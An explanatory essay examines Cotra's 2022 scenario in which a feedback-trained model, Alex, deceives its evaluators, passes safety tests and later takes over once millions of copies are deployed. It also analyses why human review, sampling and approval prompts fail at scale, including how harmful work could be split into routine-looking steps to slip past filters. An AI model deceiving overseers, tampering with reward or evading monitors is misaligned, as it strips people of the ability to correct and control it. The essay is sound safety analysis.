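# Mass deployment of a feedback-trained AI model as the point where human oversight fails

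## The 2022 scenario and what it says about deployment

Developers train advanced AI models partly by reward. The model acts, a person or an automated check scores the result, and training adjusts the model so that it tends to score higher. AI safety researchers have long worried that a very capable model could learn to deceive or manipulate whoever scores it, because that is sometimes the surest way to a high score. The worst outcome they discuss is takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over people against their will.

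Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (July 2022) is one of the most detailed accounts of how training by reward could end in takeover. Cotra wrote it at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where she later led grant-making on technical AI safety. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, she now works on risk assessment at METR, which tests what AI models can do.

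In the 2022 scenario, a company trains one model largely on human approval. The model behaves well in the laboratory and passes every safety test, then seizes control after the company deploys huge numbers of copies. Oversight, meaning people's ability to understand what a model does, judge it correctly, and stop or correct it, works in the laboratory but fails after deployment. Since the model's basic disposition is the same in both stages, what deployment changes explains most of the failure.

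### Three assumptions

Cotra argues for a conditional claim. By transformative AI she means AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future through an explosion in scientific and technological research. She thinks takeover more likely than not if three assumptions all hold:

- **Racing forward.** AI companies try hard to train the most powerful models they can, and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity combined.
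- **HFDT scales far.** HFDT stands for human feedback on diverse tasks, Cotra's name for training one model on many kinds of task by reinforcement learning (learning from reward), with human judgement central to the reward. The assumption is that this recipe, with bigger models and harder tasks but no change of strategy, eventually yields models that can advance frontier science on their own.
- **Naive safety effort.** Companies work seriously at making their models behave well from day to day, but take only the most basic and obvious measures against takeover.

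She calls the assumption about HFDT plausible and does not defend it in the post. She adopts the other two to make clear what would happen if nobody took special precautions, and says explicitly that she is not adopting them because she believes them. Late in the post, though, she suggests that competition could make "racing forward" true, and that the naive safety effort assumption might then hold in effect because the least cautious developers would be in front. A company that takes serious countermeasures falls outside the scenario, so its success would not count against the argument.

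### How Magma trains Alex

The fictional company is called Magma, and its model is called Alex. Magma wants Alex to do any research and development work that a human scientist could do at a desk with a computer. For simplicity, Cotra pretends that Alex takes in images of a screen and puts out keystrokes.

Alex first learns to predict what comes next in large bodies of text, video and other data. Then it learns to imitate people, for instance from screen captures and keystroke logs off Magma employees' laptops, which gets it as far as doing roughly the sort of thing a person would do at a computer. After that comes reinforcement learning, where most of the trouble starts. Alex works through episodes, each a long string of timesteps. In one timestep it receives an observation, takes an action, receives a new observation and sometimes gets a reward, a number that may come from a human judge,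 a game engine or another model. Training pushes Alex to maximise the discounted sum of the rewards still to come in the current episode. In standard notation, at timestep $t$ of an episode that ends at $T$, that quantity is

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at timestep $k$ and $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Cotra calls the whole sum simply "reward".

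In the post's *Appendices*, Cotra imagines an episode in which Alex investigates an odd phenomenon by forming hypotheses and running experiments, then writes a paper. She says such tasks could take many millions of timesteps. In her sketch, each episode starts with an empty memory bank, so every run of Alex begins with the same trained weights and no experiences of its own.

The tasks include mathematics puzzles, games, programming, answering questions and advising on business. Rewards in this lab phase already depend partly on measured results and partly on human judgment. Alex might earn reward both for how efficiently its code runs and for how good reviewers think the style is. For business advice, the reward depends partly on how sensible the ideas sound to evaluators and partly on what happens when people act on them. In some games, Magma shows Alex a chance to cheat unnoticed and gives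 much less reward for a win by cheating than for an honest loss. Cotra compares the evaluators to a boss who judges the staff but relies heavily on sales figures.

Magma's safety work aims for what Cotra calls behavioural safety, meaning that Alex behaves acceptably in every situation it meets in training or tests. When researchers catch Alex deceiving someone, they create training examples that give it a chance to deceive, penalise it when it does, and then test it on held-out examples. Cotra expects this to achieve behavioural safety, so that eventually no test Magma can devise reveals deceitful, illegal or harmful behaviour.

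### Playing the training game

Alex achieves this clean record in a way that Magma did not intend. Cotra assumes that a model able to do frontier research understands the world broadly and plans creatively, and from this she infers that it has a high degree of situational awareness. This is the ability to use knowledge about itself, its training, and the people who have power over it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) credits the term to her. Her spectrum runs from video-game characters, which have no situational awareness, through mice and dogs to schoolchildren who have some idea of how their teacher marks. Alex is further along, closer to a student of English who knows exactly how the professor's politics affect the grades. Magma could hardly keep this knowledge from Alex, since it reads about machine learning, writes training code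 and talks to the people who rate it.

Where evaluators make mistakes, a model in that position earns more reward by doing what they will score highly than by doing what they intend. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would score better by hiding the fact. Milder strategies include flattering the evaluators, or improving the parts of a job that they can measure at the expense of the parts they can't. Cotra uses "playing the training game" to mean acting so as to look good to those who give the reward, while knowingly disregarding their intent where that earns more reward. When she writes that Alex has an incentive to play the training game, she means only that doing so earns more reward than the alternatives. She also believes that training would find such a strategy, but that is a separate claim.

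Better evaluation changes how Alex plays the training game but does not stop it from playing. In the *Appendices*, Cotra considers a ladder of graders, in which sixth-graders mark how honestly Alex treats third-graders, ninth-graders mark how it treats sixth-graders, and so on up. Alex knows that the ladder has a top rung and can treat every episode as if the people on that rung were marking. Staged temptations have a similar limit. If Alex finds a software flaw that it can be fairly confident no engineer at Magma knows about, it can also be confident that nobody planted the flaw as a test. On Cotra's account, straightforward honesty can at best do as well as playing the training game, and only if training contains no situation in which Alex could see that deceit would earn more reward.

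In 2022 all of this was conjecture. Cotra wrote in the same appendices that the models of the day lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game, so she could learn little from simple experiments on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, cites evidence that training checkpoints of several frontier models now reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, with no special prompt to do so. The grader there is an automated process, and a model that reasons about its grader is not necessarily willing to act against its designers. Still, the evidence makes the lab half of Cotra's story much less speculative, while the deployment half remains about as speculative as it was in 2022.

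### From the lab phase to the deployment phase

The training game does limited harm in the lab. Cotra grants that if it only meant white lies and a little political pandering, it would resemble what students, employees, advertisers and politicians do all the time. Alex also runs on Magma's own servers, without free exchange with the internet, and Cotra assumes that engineers can easily shut it down or go back to an older version. She thinks escape during training is plausible but sets it aside, noting that the real risk is therefore greater than her story suggests.

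Then Magma connects hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to the internet and gives them research work that matters to its profits. Cotra's own comparison of the two settings comes down to this:

| | Lab phase | Deployment phase |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Training tasks only, with no direct access to the outside world | Many copies act on the outside world and rapidly advance science and technology |
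| Sources of reward | Doing tasks well, being helpful, looking friendly and trustworthy, telling people what they want to hear, making work look better than it is | Delivering profits or discoveries, arranging events or altering records so that results look good, coercing people into giving reward, editing the reward directly |
| Strategy | Pass every safety test, and deceive where deceit raises reward | Carry on as before while gathering power, then attempt takeover when success seems likely |
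| Damage | Limited, because people are still broadly in control | Deadly for human civilisation |

Magma keeps training Alex after deployment, which Cotra uses to mean the moment when Alex begins to act directly on the world outside the lab. The training signals now come from what Alex's copies do there, and can include human ratings, the efficiency of the chips the copies design, the success of their hypotheses in experiments, and the money they make per day. Alex still receives rewards, but Magma's researchers become less able to judge what they are rewarding, because the copies work many times faster than people and do some of their research on making themselves more numerous and more capable. The researchers end up like someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened until 2022. They can no longer tell whether a particular decision about a factory's output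 was sound, so they fall back on asking whether profits are rising and people seem better off.

Cotra treats this as a case of distribution shift, a systematic difference between the situations in which a model trained and those in which it acts. Her simple example is an image classifier that learned from clear, well-lit pictures and then has to handle dark or blurry ones. The fear with the classifier is that it will do its task badly, but Cotra fears that Alex will keep doing its task well. Alex learned in the lab to make inventive plans for getting reward in all sorts of circumstances, and if it keeps doing so competently, the best plan is eventually to seize whatever determines the reward. She therefore expects the problem to get worse as models get larger and generalise better. She argues that a model that came out of training with some other mixture of goals would probably also achieve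 them better without people in control.

Ngo and colleagues argue much as Cotra does, but they place the failure of oversight at a different point. They assume for simplicity that training ends when deployment begins. Their misaligned model behaves well for as long as it predicts that supervisors would penalise misbehaviour, then seeks power more directly once it detects that it has been deployed. In Cotra's version, people continue to penalise the model after deployment but become worse at recognising when they should. This matters for identifying when the danger begins, because the end of training has a date, whereas the loss of oversight Cotra describes sets in over a period after launch that depends on how fast the copies work and multiply.

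### The claim as a chain

Without Magma and Alex, the scenario comes down to a claim about deployment in five links:

1. A company runs many copies of one model, and their work makes still more copies possible.
2. People lose the ability to understand what the copies are doing.
3. Rewards come to depend on coarse results, since nobody can judge the individual decisions.
4. At some point seizing control becomes a better strategy for the model than continuing to comply.
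5. People cannot take control back.

Cotra argues at length for the links from copies to takeover, and she attributes the loss of control to the copies changing the world faster than people can follow. She says much less about why the loss would be permanent. If a takeover succeeds, the copies defend what they have taken. If Magma catches an early attempt, Cotra expects it to penalise the behaviour and carry on, which would mostly train the model to wait. In a footnote, she considers whether Magma might switch Alex off and observes that shutdown could be extremely costly for a company under competitive pressure.

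Dependence appears in the post mainly in that footnote. It is a state in which stopping the AI systems would have consequences that those in charge are unwilling or unable to bear. Even there, Cotra attributes those consequences to rivals who would deploy a similar system, not to society's reliance on the copies. Paul Christiano, whom she names as the person who most influenced her views on alignment, had already given reliance a larger role. The *Threat Model Literature Review* by DeepMind safety researchers summarises a story of his in which people probably learn of the danger through some catastrophic AI failures but may still be unable to act because they rely so heavily on the systems.

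In an interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published in February 2026, Cotra described a dilemma for companies that plan to rely on AI to help make AI safe. If they check everything the systems produce, they slow progress, and if they don't, they give the systems the power to take over. The 2022 post contains no discussion of reliance as developed as this, and readers who remember its scenario as a story of society growing dependent on Alex are reading later arguments into it.

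### The sharp line as a simplification

Cotra lists the clean division between lab and deployment among her simplifying assumptions. She also assumes that Magma trains Alex from scratch in one giant run, that AI has not yet sped up research much when Alex arrives, and that one general model, rather than a set of specialized ones, does the science. She writes that this is "not my mainline picture". In 2022 she expected slower progress, more division of labour between models, and years of continuous training with no real line between deploying one model and training the next. The most advanced systems would then have learned much of what they know from the work of deployed predecessors.

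She chose the sharper version because it is easier to explain, and because she thought it was more likely the sooner transformative AI arrived. She put the chance of transformative AI arriving within ten years, in roughly this way or another, at more than 5 per cent. She thought the argument would mostly carry over to the gradual version. The most important exception she saw was that a gradual world might contain other models almost as intelligent as Alex, which could perhaps supervise it better than people would. She doubted that this would be easy to turn into a working safeguard, or that there would be much time to try.

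The *Threat Model Literature Review*, by DeepMind researchers, says that releasing huge numbers of copies at once may be an unnecessary detail of the scenario, since a company could deploy in stages. Staged release would let people look for problems while few copies were running, though they would find little if the model were playing the training game. The review says HFDT may also be an unnecessary detail, since any method that produces a competent, creative planner would create a similar threat.

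Developments since have borne out their doubt about HFDT. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how training for reasoning models has moved from subjective preference to outcomes that a program can verify, such as correct final answers and code that passes its tests. Cotra allowed for automated rewards from the start and thought them more dangerous than human judgement when used alone, so her argument still covers today's models. Her timing no longer fits, however, because scoring by results is already a large part of training before deployment, while in her scenario it gains ground mainly afterwards.

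## How one trained model becomes a large and growing workforce

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. All copies share the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A company that has just finished a training run can therefore load those weights onto the machines it used for training and start a very large number of copies at once. Adding another Alex takes about as long as copying a file, rather than the decades needed to raise and educate another human engineer.

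### Counting the copies

Suppose training took $C$ operations (single additions or multiplications) over $T$ seconds. The machines then performed $C/T$ operations a second on average. If one running copy needs $f$ operations a second, the number of copies they can run is

$$N = \frac{C/T}{f}$$

A training run of $10^{26}$ operations, roughly the scale of a large run in the mid-2020s, would average about $1.16 \times 10^{19}$ operations a second if it lasted 100 days (8.64 million seconds). At that rate, the same machines could run about 1.2 million copies of a model that needs $10^{13}$ operations a second. A model would need about that many if it used 100 billion weights for each token (a word or part of a word) and wrote 50 tokens a second, since producing a token takes roughly two operations per weight.

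The number is large because training consists mostly of running the model, for what Cotra calls "a huge number of subjective years". In the illustration, the computing that went into training would keep a single copy going for about 317,000 years. A bigger model does not by itself mean fewer copies. By the usual rules of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of training data, and running takes about two per weight for each token produced. The number of weights cancels out, which leaves

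$$N \approx \frac{3D}{sT}$$

where $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data and $s$ is the number of tokens each copy produces per second.

In practice, several things would lower the count. Chips usually run further below their top speed when generating text than when training, because they must repeatedly fetch weights from memory. At a third of the rate reached in training, they could run 400,000 copies instead of 1.2 million. Memory capacity can also limit the count. Copies on the same chips can share one set of weights, but each needs its own memory for its task, and long tasks can fill that memory before the copies use all the chips' computing power. The company also has to pay for electricity or rent after training ends, and it may want the machines for its next model.

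On the other hand, the machines that trained the model may be a small share of the company's machines. The research group Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, each able to do about $10^{15}$ operations a second. If each chip ran at a tenth of that speed, together they would run about 17 million copies of the model in the illustration.

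Cotra also expected each copy to work much faster than a person, so one copy is not equivalent to one human worker. The extra speed would come from the chips needed for memory. In 2022 she estimated that about ten of the leading chips of the day could match the computing power of a human brain, but that it would take about 1,000 to store as much information as a brain does. A model of that size, spread over 1,000 chips, would have enough computing power to use each weight about 100 times as often per second as a brain uses each synapse. The company could use the surplus to run each copy faster, or it could run more copies on the same chips at a slower speed.

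### Hundreds of thousands or hundreds of millions

Cotra has Magma deploy "hundreds of thousands or millions" of copies, which fits the illustration. Holden Karnofsky, her colleague at the time, reached a much larger number in 2022, when he argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could still defeat all of humanity combined, simply because there could be so many of them. He assumed a model that arrives around 2036, takes $10^{30}$ operations to train and needs $10^{14}$ operations a second to run. The compute used to train it could then run one copy for about 300 million years, or several hundred million copies for a year each. He estimated that this was more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

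Karnofsky and Cotra use the same method. His number is nearly 300 times the illustration's because he assumes 10,000 times as much training compute, which is only partly offset by his assumptions that each copy takes ten times as much compute to run and that the copies run for a year instead of 100 days. If powerful AI arrives sooner and is trained with less compute, the starting workforce would be smaller.

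A million copies might be hard to use well at first. Somebody has to divide up the work, keep the copies from repeating each other's tasks, and combine the results. New drugs need trials and new machines need factories, however many researchers there are. Software is easier because a copy can write a program, run it and see whether it works without waiting for anyone. AI research is largely software, so it is a natural place for the first big effects to appear. It is also the work that most directly produces more and better copies.

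### The growth loop

Cotra describes three ways the copies' work increases their number or ability. They can design more efficient chips, so a fixed hardware budget runs more copies. They can earn money through better products, trading or drug research, and Magma spends the money on more hardware. They can also improve the AI software, so each copy thinks better or needs less computing. More copies then do more of this work. Cotra expects the result to be explosive, with "decades of innovation" packed into months.

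These routes differ greatly in speed. Magma can apply a software improvement to every copy almost at once, but a better chip must first be designed and manufactured, which usually takes years.

Money falls somewhere in between, and that part of the loop is already under way. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he had figures for. More revenue buys more computing, which makes better models, which bring in more revenue. But the world's supply of chips is much harder to increase eightfold in a year than revenue is. AI companies and their suppliers already invest close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks that much faster growth in computing would require dramatic changes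 in the economy. A single company can increase its computing faster than the world's supply grows for a while by buying a larger share, because most AI computing, by Epoch AI's estimate, does not go to frontier AI.

### When the loop speeds up

Whether such a loop accelerates depends on a race between the growing research workforce and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists often model the race with an equation like this one:

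$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = k\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a company gets from a fixed stock of computers, and the left-hand side is the growth rate of $A$. $L$ is the amount of research labour. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour helps, $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves, and $k$ is a constant.

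When people do all the research, $L$ grows only as fast as companies can hire. When copies of the model do it, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the labour the same computers provide, so $L$ grows in proportion to $A$. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, this rate rises as the software improves. If $\lambda$ is smaller, the software keeps improving but the growth rate falls.

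The main objection is that research needs experiments as well as researchers. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of software progress as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. With computing fixed, doubling the labour raises the pace by only about 46 per cent, and doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times the labour. METR (2026) guessed at the same figure in a July note on Anthropic's researchers. METR also warns that a researcher who produces eight times as much code may produce much less than eight times as much research.

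If computing for experiments stayed fixed, $\lambda$ in the growth condition would be at most 0.55. The usual reply is that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same computers. If the computing needed per experiment fell in inverse proportion to $A$, the bottleneck would disappear from the equation. Whether it would fall that much depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, and the evidence somewhat favours the sceptics. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that matter more at larger training scales, and that much of what is called algorithmic progress may be better data. If so, researchers will need large training runs to recognise some of the most valuable ideas.

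Nobody can yet say with confidence which side of the line AI research is on. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress nearly tenfold. But the later steps of Cotra's argument don't require an explosion. A million fast copies could do more work than people can follow even if growth slowed every year.

### How far the loop runs in 2026

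Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not regard the loop of AI building AI as closed. *When AI builds itself* includes a timeline of the company's own work, in which agents can now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The timeline places agents building and training models themselves at an unspecified future date.

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development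 amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although the companies do give it access and free use of their models.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Its estimates vary a good deal with the method:

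| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The lower figure for all developers might mean that the index underrates Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up. It might also mean that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

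The cause of the acceleration matters as much to the growth loop as its pace. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls that judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Tadepalli's objection concerns the computing that researchers use for experiments, which is separate from training compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy them more computing, and once he counts that extra computing, AI's share falls below half. This correction weakens the case for a loop that runs on software alone more than it weakens the case for Cotra's loop, in which the copies earn money that buys hardware, and the hardware speeds up research.

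Progress has also sped up before for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and Epoch AI found that they have improved about two to three times as fast as other models on three of the four measures it examined. METR itself thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

Outsiders can check only part of METR's case. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, and METR says much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears most directly on the growth condition, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz,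 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, while a lot of research work has none, such as deciding which questions to pursue.

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes a stronger claim from Cotra, who now works at METR, that on her reading of the assessment, "dramatic acceleration" in the policy's sense seems to have already happened. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. That is still much slower than decades of progress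 in months, but the part of Cotra's loop that runs through AI research has probably started.

### Whether the copies would act as one party

Cotra describes the copies collectively as an "Alex civilization" with its own interests. This assumption needs some defence, because a million human employees would not form a single group with shared interests.

Every copy of Alex has the same weights, so if training has left Alex with a tendency to deceive its supervisors in certain circumstances, every copy that meets those circumstances will tend to do it. People in a human workforce have different faults, and honest workers often get in the way of dishonest ones. Identical copies have the same blind spots, which is also a reason to worry about using some of them to check others. The copies might not need to communicate to act together, because a copy that sees a good moment to stop complying could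 infer that other copies with the same information will see it too.

Shared weights also help people. When Magma finds a fault in one copy, it learns something about all of them and can send a correction to every copy at once.

But copies with the same dispositions can still have incompatible goals. If each copy ends up seeking only the reward in its own episode, the copies share no goal, and one might earn reward by exposing another. Cotra mentions training methods that would give copies an incentive to point out each other's lies, though she thinks all of these methods would require significant caution. Even if a takeover could bring every copy more reward, each would have to rely on the others to share it. Coordination would be much easier if training had given Alex a goal about the world at large, such as freeing AI systems from human control, because every copy could then pursue the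 same outcome.

Differences in work and information would also make coordination harder. In Cotra's story, copies specialise, partly through what they see during an episode and partly through further training, which can change their weights. A copy that designs chips may not know what a copy in the finance department has learned, and may misjudge whether it is time to act. Copies could message each other to solve this problem, but people could intercept the messages. However, AI agents have already worked together, and METR has examined their collaboration in the hacking incident that involved OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face.

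Rival companies would have their own models, which might compete with Alex or report it. Karnofsky was not much reassured by the idea that such rivalry would create a balance of power. He argued that if AI systems collectively have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate, the outcome depends on their total number and resources compared with humanity's. This is right if they are willing to cooperate, but he assumes that they would be, which is in dispute. Similar training methods might give rival models similar aims, but two models that both aim to control the same computers have a reason to fight over them. Their rivalry could give people more time to respond, or it could become a conflict that people can't stop.

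A takeover attempt would not need every copy to join. One per cent of 1.2 million copies is 12,000, which is a large conspiracy by human standards. The attempt would still have to go unnoticed by the other 99 per cent, or count on them not to report it.

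## Why people can no longer check the work

The idea that people could lose control of machines simply by being slow is older than modern AI. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), presented it at a scientific meeting in Chicago in December 1959. In the version printed in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the common assumption that a machine stays under control because people can always step in. He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but their understanding could come long after the machine had finished its task, when criticism would be useless. Similarly, a driver with good eyes and good brakes can still react too late to avoid hitting a wall.

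An off switch is of limited help because people need information to know when to use it. Wiener compared people without that information to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot sense whether they are falling. In his industrial example, a bottle factory produces as much as it can, and its owner goes bankrupt over unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

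Cotra's viewer from 1700, who watches a sped-up film of everything up to 2022, has too little time to react, which is Wiener's problem, and also doesn't know what a computer or a vaccine is. Slowing the film would give him time to react, but he would learn what these things are only if someone kept stopping it to teach him. Magma could likewise teach its researchers and hold the copies to a pace that people can follow, but it would lose most of the benefit of deploying them.

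People can fail to check work because there is too much of it, because it arrives too fast, or because it is too hard to judge. More reviewers help with volume, and making copies of the model wait for approval helps with speed. Neither helps much when a reviewer has had time to read a whole chip design and still can't tell whether it is sound.

### What a sample can find

Suppose a company employs 1,000 reviewers, each of whom checks 20 items a day, and runs a million copies that each produce 50 items a day. The reviewers check 20,000 items out of 50 million, or 0.04 per cent. If they choose items at random, the chance that they catch at least one of $h$ harmful acts is

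$$P = 1-(1-qs)^h$$

where $s$ is the share of the work they see and $q$ is the chance that a reviewer who sees a harmful act recognises it as harmful.

| Harmful acts that day | Reviewers recognise every one they see | Reviewers recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The sample works well for finding common faults. If 1 per cent of all items contained a mistake that reviewers could recognise, they would see about 200 cases every day. Even fairly rare misconduct is likely to be found if it continues. A thousand harmful acts a day for a week would give reviewers a 94 per cent chance of catching at least one, and one clear case would be a warning about every copy. But ten harmful acts on a single day, such as opening ten backdoors into important computer systems, would almost certainly go undetected.

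Hiring more people is an expensive way to close this gap. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of the ten acts, the company would have to review about 26 per cent of all the work, which would take nearly 650,000 reviewers, and reviewing all of it would take 2.5 million.

A sensible company would check money transfers and changes to security settings more closely than spelling corrections, rather than choosing items entirely at random. A filter that made harmful acts 100 times as likely to reach a reviewer would raise the chance of catching at least one of the ten from 0.4 per cent to about a third. But people can't sort 50 million items a day, so the filter would have to be automatic, and would probably be an AI system itself. A model that knew roughly what the filter flagged could also split a harmful project into steps that each look routine.

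### Approving actions before they happen

A reviewer who checks 20 items in an eight-hour day spends 24 minutes on each. In that time, the million copies finish another 833,000 items, some of which may build on the one under review. If the reviewer finds a fault, they have to trace it through any later work that builds on that item.

The company could require human approval before any copy does something that people cannot undo. This would deal with Wiener's problem for those actions, since none would happen until someone had reviewed it. But with the same 1,000 reviewers, each copy could take only one such action every 50 days. This limit would matter less in some physical work, because a new factory takes a long time to build and a drug trial takes years, so people would have time to examine the plans. They would have much less time in software, finance and computer security, where a copy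 can act within seconds.

Approval also works as a check only if someone reads the request. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93 per cent of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness, but people who nearly always click "yes" are likely to stop reading. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an Anthropic study from February 2026, found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is a reasonable way to handle mistakes they can reverse, but with other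 mistakes they may, like Wiener's driver, react too late.

Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers for its 2026 *State of Code* report. It found that 96 per cent did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48 per cent said they always checked it before committing it to a project. Sonar profits from this worry, and self-reports are not very reliable, though people would probably exaggerate how much they check.

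At AI companies, the amount of work per person is rising quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, while people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on such agents. Nobody could closely read everything that much computing produces in a day.

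OpenAI has also estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

People therefore still step in, or the agent fails, on more than half of these tasks. That gives people many chances to notice what the agents are doing, but they will have fewer as the agents improve. Someone can still review a task that needed no help once it is finished, but the reviewer has to reconstruct hours of work from the result. Agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring a training run is a form of checking,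 so people are already delegating some of the checking to agents.

### Wrong work that looks right

In the sampling example, $q$ stands for the reviewers' ability to recognise a fault. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how training affects this ability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model against an automatic imitation of human ratings, because asking a person to rate every answer would cost too much.

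The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge the answer, with the passage in front of them. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it and write tests for it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after the training.

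The training made people more likely to approve the model's output but barely made the output more correct:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward imitates judges of this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, reward imitates general user preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
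| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The evaluators in the first row ended up doing worse than chance, since guessing between two answers would be wrong half the time. On the programming task, the trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs now often passed all of them. Lack of effort does not explain the errors, because evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. On the questions, the trained model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent.

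Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs may be fooled in the same way. They also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

The study is poor evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. In 2025, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined its code and reported serious bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they did not find the effect. The programming reward was also an artificial stand-in for human judgement, although it agreed with the evaluators nearly as closely as they agreed with each other.

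It is better evidence about the evaluators, who did read those outputs and approve more of the wrong ones, whatever was wrong with the training. The models were small, with about seven billion weights, and were not planning anything. A reward that favoured passing the sort of check that hurried people make was enough. More time would probably help, and the evaluators had much less than the 24 minutes in the sampling example. But they were judging only a short program or a single argument, while a reviewer of Alex's work might have 24 minutes for something that would have taken a skilled person a week.

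### Measuring models on longer tasks

The organisations that measure AI capabilities have a similar difficulty. METR rates models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of 20 November, found that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

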